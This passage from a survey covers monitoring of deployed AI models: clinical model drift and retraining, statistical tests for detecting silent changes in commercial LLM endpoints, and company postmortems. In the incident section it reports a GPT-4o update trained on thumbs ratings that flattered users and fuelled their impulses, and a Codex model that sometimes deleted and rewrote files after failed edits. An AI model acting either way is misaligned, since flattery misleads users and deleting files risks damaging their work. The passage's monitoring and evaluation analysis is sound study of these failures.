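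The size of the benefit is doubtful too. Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the paper's results for separate groups of diagnoses. Even if the updated model had reached 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The figure may be a misprint, and it is not a sound basis for estimating what a hospital would gain.

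The study is more informative about which changes matter. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, caused no detectable shift at two hospitals. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered a blood test for heart failure, which a team watching only for new laboratory equipment would have missed. That change caused a detectable shift, and the AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26.

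### When retraining does harm

A refit on too few cases can be worse than an outdated model. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested different updates to a score that identifies teenagers who have attempted suicide. Refitting on 250 new labelled cases lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043 in each of the four surveys from 2017 to 2023, and also worsened the Brier score. This is probably because a typical sample of 250 contained only 19 to 27 attempts, so the refitted model learned the peculiarities of those few teenagers.

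More data is not always better, however. In Toronto, updating on long stretches of data led to overfitting and to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier. The researchers got their best results by updating on the previous 60 days of data.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns of a different danger, that retraining on labels the model itself has changed can remove useful signals, as happened in the simulation that Gotkine reported. The paper also points out that researchers have tested updating methods mainly on research databases. These tests replay old records, so no doctor responds to the updated model and this kind of harm cannot occur.

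Teams can guard against overfitting by holding out some of the recent labelled cases and replacing the old model only if the new one does better on them. This check does not protect against altered labels, because the held-out labels are distorted in the same way. If early treatment has made high-risk patients look low-risk in the records, a model that rates them low-risk will score better.

### A sepsis alert in San Diego

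COMPOSER provides evidence from live use, but its study examined how an alert affected patients, not the repair of a model. The system estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. It marks unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" and raises no alert for them. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

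*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines the introduction of the model, called COMPOSER, at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health in December 2022. The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. Both departments started on the same day, so there was no concurrent group without the alert. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to the earlier monthly death rates, allowing for age, severity of illness, COVID-19 and season, and used it to predict what death rates would have been without COMPOSER.

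Of the later patients, 11.4% were predicted to die in hospital and 9.5% did. This reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 additional survivors.

The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from a rise that the statistical model predicted but that didn't happen. Some rise was plausible, because the five months included winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on that prediction being right. The death rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

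The alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis, because the study's definition required doctors to have ordered blood cultures and several days of antibiotics. The number who met this definition rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the extra patients were milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alert had saved no one. Recorded severity was about the same in both periods, which makes this less likely.

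The study tested the alert as part of a whole service. Over six months of preparation, a team surveyed and trained the nurses, while physicians reviewed predictions that did not yet trigger alerts and had the algorithm adjusted. Each alert gave a nurse the main reasons for it and a way to message the doctor. In over half of cases, nurses said they would notify the doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. But these patients may have looked sicker to the nurses, in which case doctors would have treated them faster anyway.

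A rough calculation suggests the alerts alone may not account for the whole estimated benefit. The system raised 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 during the study. In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, 20% of alerts were correct. At that rate, about 225 alerts would have been for patients with sepsis, of whom around 26 would have died at the predicted rate of 11.4%. Saving 22 of those 26 would be extraordinary. More of the alerts may have been correct than in the earlier tests, or these patients may have been much sicker than average. The training may also have made staff more alert to sepsis in all patients, a possibility Boussina and colleagues raise, or the estimate may be too high.

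None of this shows what abstention contributed. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it reduced false alarms by 75%, but measuring its effect on patients would require running the same model with abstention in some places and without it in others.

### A monitor in routine use

Hospitals have published few accounts of what happens to AI systems after launch. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* covers 20 studies, of which only two evaluated a tool after deployment, and one of those two interviewed 16 clinicians about workflow and usability. Luis and colleagues ran their monitoring service inside hospitals, but on stored X-rays.

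COMPOSER has a monitor in routine use. A dashboard tracks the median of every input and compares it with limits from the training data. Staff also check the model's sensitivity and the share of correct alerts "biweekly". A plan written in advance calls for retraining if performance falls below a set threshold. By the time of publication, this had never happened. Boussina and colleagues don't report how often an input left its limits or what staff did about it, so the share of alarms that were real is unknown.

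The absence of retraining is weak evidence that the model stayed accurate. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, each check would cover about 110 patients with sepsis, based on the study's numbers. At a sensitivity of 80%, chance alone would move the measured value by up to 7 points either way, so a single check could easily miss a fall of 5 points. Checking medians can also miss a fault, because a median hardly moves when one patient in ten has a corrupted value.

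### The missing experiment

A hospital that repairs a model after an alarm and then sees the model's score recover can easily give the repair too much credit. Suppose the model's true accuracy is always 90%, and the hospital measures it on 200 labelled cases each month and repairs the model whenever the result is below 87%. Chance alone will produce a result that low in about one month in 15, and those results will average about 86%. The following month's result will average 90% with or without a repair, so even a useless repair would appear to raise accuracy by about 4 points.

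A comparison group would help show whether acting on an alarm restores performance. Researchers could recruit hospitals that use the same model and randomly assign half of them to a monitor with a fixed repair procedure, while the others continue their usual checks. Every hospital would label a random sample of cases in the same way, so that researchers could compare true performance as well as the number of alarms. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomisation where feasible for AI-enabled workflows in general. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial for monitoring.

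Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional trials suit clinical AI poorly because a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. This objection applies less to a trial of monitoring, where researchers would randomise the maintenance procedure, which can stay the same while the models change. They would still need to measure patients' outcomes as well as accuracy because, as Fosset and colleagues point out, an accurate model stops helping patients if staff no longer act on its alerts, and a decline in accuracy may do no harm if clinicians already override the bad predictions.

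Recruiting enough hospitals is the harder problem. If one model in five suffers a harmful decline each year, a one-year trial with 40 hospitals would have about four such cases in each of its two groups, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A more efficient design would monitor every hospital and randomise whether the model is repaired immediately after an alarm or three months later, because every alarm would then provide data on the effect of repair. An ethics committee could reasonably allow the delay after a drift alarm whose meaning is uncertain, but not after labels have shown that the model is missing patients who need treatment.

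## Outside measurement of commercial language-model services

A company that builds its product on a commercial language model, unlike a hospital that runs its own, leaves the provider to decide when the model changes. The company sends requests to an *endpoint*, a network address through which the provider serves the model, and gets text back. The provider may meanwhile retrain the model, edit its standing instructions, move it to other hardware, or save money by storing its parameters with fewer digits (*quantisation*). Bugs that the provider discloses only later can also lower the quality. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that the endpoint can stay available and fast throughout, so the usual checks of uptime and delay don't reveal such changes.

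Customers have reason to run their own checks. A developer may have tuned prompts to one version of a model, a researcher may need to repeat an experiment on that version, and a regulator may have assessed it assuming the provider would keep serving it.

### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known outside measurement dates from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

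The fall in the programming score came from formatting. In June, GPT-4 put its code between the marks that chat windows use to display code, and a Python interpreter rejects those marks. When the researchers stripped away everything but the code, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed. The service therefore got much worse for customers whose software ran the output directly, although it improved for programmers who copied the code by hand. Formatting can also make an improvement look larger than it is. GPT-4's score on questions that require several searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because in March the surrounding software could not read its answers, even correct ones.

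The result on primes is also doubtful. The first version of the study asked only about primes, so the right answer was always yes. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, without really doing the divisions in either month. The figures above come from a later version, in which half the numbers are composite, but they are still weak evidence that GPT-4 could recognise primes in March. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range tested end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those composite and all other numbers prime would give a score of about 84%, the same as GPT-4's in March.

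In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, one of the researchers, said it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately, so it doesn't show that an endpoint can change unannounced.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the original weights, which Meta publishes. In the summer of 2024, responses from 11 of the endpoints differed from the original model's by more than chance would explain. Some differed more than the responses of an entirely different model would have. Each comparison cost less than a dollar, but repeating it every hour would cost a customer thousands of dollars a year per endpoint.

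### One letter in, one token out

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same request can produce different answers, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. One unusual answer is therefore not evidence that the service has changed, so a test has to compare samples of answers from two periods.

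Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare the probabilities instead of the text. Their method works as follows:

1. Send the letter "x", and ask for one token of output and the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Collect several such responses in each of two periods.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. Where a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
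4. Compute the test statistic S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens.
5. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.8, −1.0 and −3.1 in the second. Then S is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3, or 0.2. If 3 shuffles in 1,000 give 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

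The method works only with providers that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them.

To validate it, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using changes such as fine-tuning, adding noise and removing some weights. With ten responses from each version, S separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670, and repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878. The difference between S and the algebra questions could be due to chance. But logprob tracking was much better at finding small changes and could reliably detect the loss of one weight in 1,000.

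Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly monitoring with their method at $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for the algebra questions. By the paper's token counts, these figures cover one response to each prompt per hour. Collecting ten new responses every hour and comparing them with a stored reference sample would cost about $1.40, $1,460 and $3,320 a year, respectively. The new method would still be about 1,000 times cheaper than Gao and colleagues' test. With one response an hour, evidence of a change builds up slowly. In the field, the researchers compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, so a change takes a day to have its full effect on S.

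Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly serve closed models, had three in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 in about 31 endpoint-years.

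Nobody outside the providers knew when the models had changed, so the researchers set strict thresholds for an alarm. S had to exceed 1.0, meaning that tokens became on average about 2.7 times more or less probable, and it had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The method could detect far smaller changes in the laboratory, so the 37 changes counted probably leave out many small ones. The count also includes at least one change that was probably superficial, in which the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

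### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Most endpoints return only text. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method called B3IT, which uses prompts on which a model's two best tokens are tied. At temperature T, the ratio of the two probabilities is

p₁/p₂ = exp(gap / T),

where the gap is the difference between the scores from which the model computes the probabilities. If the gap is 0, the two tokens are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the model opens a gap of 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 50.5 to 49.5, and detecting that would take thousands of responses. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1, so one of the answers disappears. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature.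 Exact ties ought to be almost impossible, but rounding makes them fairly common.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Collect 50 reference responses to each of five such prompts.
3. At every check, collect three new responses to each prompt.
4. For each prompt, compute the *total variation distance*, ½ Σ |p(token) − q(token)|, where p and q are the token's shares of the old and new responses. Average this over the five prompts.

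If a model gave two answers equally often before and has not changed, three new responses give an average distance of 0.25 by chance. The distance is 0.5 if the model now always gives one of those two answers, and 1 if it always gives a third.

B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. That cost covers all 15 responses in each check, so it should be compared with the $1.40 figure for logprob tracking rather than the $0.14 figure. The best competing text-only method had an AUROC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

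The paper's headline figure of 131 commercial endpoints refers to a search for suitable prompts, which found at least one on 102 of them. Daily monitoring over 23 days covered an earlier selection of 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes. This is 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the logprob-tracking study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the figures don't show that changes became more frequent.

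### Short answers to fixed prompts

Both of these methods examine only the first token (or, for some reasoning models, the first word). Leshin and colleagues' *Stability Monitor* compares slightly longer responses, and it uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so it doesn't need a new search after each change. It sends 800 requests, spread over the fixed prompts, and converts every response into a list of numbers that represents the text. For each prompt, it then computes the *energy distance* between the old and new responses:

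2 × average distance between old and new − average distance among old − average distance among new.

If these averages are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.42, the energy distance is 0.18. The system adds up the distances for all prompts and obtains a p-value by shuffling the old and new responses within each prompt. It then combines the p-values from successive checks into a running total of evidence, much like the gambler's stake in WATCH. When this total passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest responses its new baseline.

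The researchers tested five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves. The system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and quantisation at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change set off exactly one alarm. This validation is much smaller than the one using 290 altered models, and the paper does not report a long-run false-alarm rate.

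In November 2025, the researchers monitored several providers of Kimi K2. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint recorded a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, recorded none. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over machines with different hardware or software, which can make an endpoint look permanently unstable even when the model stays the same.

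| | Logprob tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must return | Log probabilities | Text | Text |
| Requests per check in the field | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Usual interval in the field | 1 hour | 1 day | A few hours |
| Alarms that a provider confirmed | None | 1 | 1 |

### What the providers answered

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

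The two confirmations in the table concern different events. Together AI's public changelog shows that in January 2026 it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. This change matches one of B3IT's eight alarms. Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Both alarms were correct, but neither confirmation shows whether customers got better or worse results.

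Providers can also make monitoring more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, but not when they used OpenAI's own service. This minimum would raise the yearly cost of sending one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70.

### Telling a loss of quality from a harmless change

None of the three methods checks responses against correct answers, so an alarm can mean an improvement, a harmless software update or a loss of quality. Some newer tests are designed to ignore harmless differences and react only when a provider substitutes another model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge that the model consistently answers differently from other models. It caught all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself,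 but with so few comparisons the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It adjusts for shifts that affect all responses, then counts the responses that are still improbable for the advertised model.

These tests would help a customer who pays for one model and gets another, but they don't measure quality. Together AI's replacement was newer and twice as large, and may have been better at many tasks. Quality can also fall without a substitution. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats changes within an endpoint as a separate problem, because the provider considers the model the same throughout.

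To find out whether quality has fallen, the customer needs to ask the same questions, with known answers, before and after the change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts Quinn McNemar's 1947 test to this comparison. The test uses only the questions whose result changed, of which b went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. If accuracy hasn't changed, each switch is equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

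Suppose a model gets 60% of 5,000 questions right before a change and 59.2% after it, with 145 answers going from right to wrong and 105 from wrong to right. An analyst who treated the two percentages as coming from separate sets of questions would calculate a 21% probability of such a fall by chance. The coin calculation gives 0.7%. Pairing also reduces the number of labels needed. If 5% of the results switch, about 770 questions are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 88%, whereas separate samples would need about 3,000 questions before the change and another 3,000 after it.

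Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the test on several open models with up to 25,282 questions. Rerunning a Llama model, or moving it to other software or hardware, switched 1.3% to 2.8% of the results without a significant loss of accuracy. Two ways of reducing its numerical precision switched 8.7% and 9.0%. One left accuracy practically unchanged and the other lowered it by 0.79 percentage points, and the test flagged only the second. The share of results that switch is therefore a poor guide to how much quality is lost. The researchers also claim to detect a fall of only 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. The smallest p-value was 2.5%, and they applied three versions of the test to each of 17 altered configurations, so a few results like that would occur by chance.

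In the same calculation, clearly more switches from right to wrong than from wrong to right indicate a loss on the customer's tasks, and the reverse indicates an improvement. If the two counts are about equal, the change was harmless for those tasks, or its effect was too small to detect with that number of questions.

The experience with ChatGPT suggests scoring each answer twice, once as the customer's software receives it and once with the formatting removed. For GPT-4's code in 2023, the first score would have fallen by 42 points and the second risen by 18. The customer would then have known to change the software that reads the answers rather than look for another model.

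Such a test has a moderate cost because many questions are uninformative. Kübler and colleagues ran one set of 12,032 questions ten times with a little randomness and found that 5,604 always had the same result. Leaving those out nearly halved the set but kept 86% to 89% of the switches in two altered versions of the model. A customer could run the reduced set only after a cheap detector raises an alarm, but would need to have collected the first round of answers already, because the customer may be unable to query the old model once the provider has replaced it.

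## Incident reports: what company monitoring missed

Outsiders can measure a change in a service, but usually only the provider knows what caused it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of periods when users complained that a model or a coding tool had got worse. Four of these accounts, covering April 2025 to April 2026, give enough dates and causes to reconstruct what went wrong. Most of what the companies report has no other source, including Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality on purpose.

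### An update that did well in its trial

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause lay in the last stage of training. The model writes replies to a prompt, several *reward signals* rate each reply, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 against 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering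 reply scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.68. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on stored sets of questions and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Both results were good. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning, so the users' approval was weak evidence of quality. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch, who reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

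By Sunday, April 27, two days after everyone had the update, usage data and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, five days after the release began.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches because of such doubts, even when the A/B test looks good. Outsiders can't tell how many good updates this rule would delay, because OpenAI didn't publish how often its testers doubted updates that turned out fine.

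### Three faults in the servers

Anthropic's first case, described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), involved three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models for customers, not a change to the model itself.

The first began on August 5, 2025. Anthropic was preparing servers for requests with a very long *context window*, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. A routing error sent 0.8% of all requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to these servers, where ordinary short requests got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load over its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the error began, but the fix didn't reach all of its own platform until September 16.

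A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If a service misroutes 0.8% of requests independently, a user who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too. Some users therefore had consistently poor service, while most noticed nothing.

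The second bug came from a wrong setting introduced on August 25 on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

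The third bug was hidden until engineers at Anthropic removed a workaround for an earlier one. A model's software picks each token from the most probable candidates, and in December 2024 the engineers found that on TPUs it sometimes dropped the most probable one, because parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision. In a 16-bit format, for example, probabilities of 40.01% and 40.05% both become 40.04%, so one part of the software can treat two tokens as tied while another ranks one higher. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. This exposed a fault they hadn't known about in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some combinations of model and batch size.

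This bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic rolled back the code change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. It then noticed user reports about Claude Opus 3 that fitted the bug, and rolled back the change for that model on September 12. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It also switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

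### Three changes to a coding tool

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software between the user and the model. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile, but many users disagreed. Anthropic tried to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed with the default, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

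The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to why it made an edit. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, and deletes it after a period without activity. The new code was supposed to work as follows:

1. Check whether the user has been away for more than an hour, in which case the stored copy has gone anyway.
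2. If so, delete the old reasoning once, so that there is less text to process again.
3. From then on, keep all new reasoning as before.

The bug made the program delete the old reasoning again at every later turn of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

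Anthropic believes the same bug explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, because each deletion made the stored copy useless and the next request used up more of the user's limit. If so, telemetry would have shown a rise in requests that couldn't use the stored copy. Anthropic didn't report whether anyone was tracking that number.

The third change, made on April 16, added an instruction to the model's standing instructions to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed the standing instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that this addition lowered results by 3%. Anthropic removed the addition on April 20.

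### Many complaints and no single cause

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a less tidy case. Complaints increased around September 15, 2025, when the company launched a new model for it, but neither staff experience nor the main product statistics gave any immediate sign of trouble. In late October, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to work on nothing else for a week. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that they had found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. They had found several smaller ones:

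- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it.
- When a conversation fills the context window, Codex replaces it with a summary. Performance fell with each such replacement, and the share of sessions that included one was growing.
- When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could cause damage if something interrupted it halfway.
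- A bug in how the software restricts the model's choice of tokens made it switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Some of the complaints may reflect a distribution shift. Sessions had stayed about the same length in recent weeks, but users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and the team's evaluations favoured simple setups. The team also ruled out several possible causes, including two unintended line breaks in every request, recent changes to the prompts, and the web search option.

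### Did the investigation miss a regression?

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, a Codex user, claims that OpenAI missed a serious fault caused by a change it merged on September 30, 2025, and released the next day. Codex runs other programs on the user's computer, and some of those rely on settings that tell them where to find shared libraries. As a security precaution, the new version deleted these settings when it started. On some computers, numerical programs could then no longer find the fast mathematics library or the graphics card's software, and switched to much slower methods without an error message. Fitch reported the fault on GitHub, a site for sharing code, on January 8, 2026.

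OpenAI's own records confirm the core of this. Its fix removed the start-up code from Codex and refers to both Fitch's report and another with a lower number. GitHub numbers reports in order, so somebody had raised a related problem before Fitch did. In the release notes announcing the fix, OpenAI thanked Fitch and mentioned "10x+ performance regressions". That figure may repeat Fitch's measurement, in which a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it.

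Going by these dates, users had the fault for 100 days, and it was present throughout the October investigation, whose report doesn't mention it. The engineers had run evaluations on every version of Codex since 0.40, including the first faulty version, 0.43, but their test computers probably didn't depend on the deleted settings. In December, Bolin (2025), an OpenAI engineer, fixed another fault in the same start-up code, which made Codex crash if a setting's name contained a letter such as Ö. That fix left the deletion in place.

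However, the fault doesn't explain the complaints behind the October investigation, which began around September 15, two weeks before the faulty version existed. "Performance" in the release notes means speed on certain computers, so the fault did not make the model's answers worse, except perhaps when a slow program ran out of time. In a longer version of his account, Fitch says that OpenAI's team investigated "for weeks" and that the fault was the main obstacle to Codex directing other agents. But Tibo describes one week of full-time work, and neither the fix nor the release notes mention other agents.

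### Causes, checks and delays

The table counts days from the start of a release to the main fix. Anthropic gave both August 25 and August 26 as the start of the token-selection bug, so the delay for that bug is uncertain by a day.

| Fault | Share affected | Checks that raised no alarm | Who noticed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: training rewarded flattery | All GPT-4o use in ChatGPT | Stored tests, A/B test | OpenAI, from usage data and user feedback | 5 |
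| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Benchmarks, spot checks, canary release | Users | 30 |
| Claude: nonsensical tokens | Not published | The same | Users | 8 |
| Claude: best token dropped | Not published | The same | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | 9–10 and 17–18 |
| Codex: several small faults | Under 0.25% of sessions for the language bug, others not published | Staff use, product statistics | Users | Unknown |
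| Codex: deleted library settings | Some computers | Tests of each version | A user | 100 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | Users who kept the default | None, since tests had found a small loss | Users | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning history | Sessions resumed after an hour | Code review, automatic tests, staff use | Users | 15 |
| Claude Code: limit on words | Not published | Weeks of internal tests | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 |

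The entry "users" for the first two Claude bugs is a simplification. Anthropic says user reports started the investigation and helped isolate the faults, but doesn't say who identified each one.

### Why the checks found so little

The delays don't correspond to the severity of the faults. The GPT-4o update affected everyone, and OpenAI reversed it within days. The routing error affected few requests at first but lasted a month. A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in an average over all traffic. Suppose normal accuracy is 90% and a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. A single test with the same error rates as in the earlier calculations would need around 870,000 labelled answers to detect that drop. In the worst hour, accuracy would have fallen by 1.6 points,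 and 2,300 labelled answers collected within that hour would have been enough.

Testing each type of server separately would have taken only about 70 short requests per type, because the full 10-point difference would have been visible. The choice of where to run tests can therefore matter more than the number of questions. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and that these did not show the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Such tests would have caught the routing error only if their requests were routed in the same way as customers' requests.

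Several faults were active at once, which made their causes hard to separate. In the last week of August, all three serving bugs were active, on different models and different hardware, so two customers with the same complaint could have different problems. The first two changes to Claude Code overlapped for 12 days. After Anthropic restored the old default on April 7, the assistant remained forgetful in long sessions for another three days, so anyone judging that first repair by user complaints might have concluded that it had failed. Between March 4 and April 20, only the six days after April 10 were free of all three changes.

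Staff also missed problems in products they used every day because their versions differed from the ones customers had. Many at Anthropic were using a build of Claude Code for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments then made the reasoning-history bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public build. OpenAI had the same problem six months earlier. Its Codex team began by moving all employees to the setup that customers had, and removed more than 60 of the switches that turn features on for only some users. The start-up code that deleted library settings also ran only in the released version of Codex, so programmers working with a development build would never have triggered it.

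Anthropic's privacy rules slowed one investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. Removing the limits would reduce users' privacy. A compromise is to ask users for the conversation when they complain, as OpenAI did with Codex.

More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped where no test covered the property that changed. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's automated tests for Claude Code included a session left idle for an hour and then resumed for several turns, the only situation in which the reasoning bug appeared. A canary release would have failed too, because it reveals a fault only if somebody measures the affected property in the small group that receives it first.

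### What the companies' own tests did find

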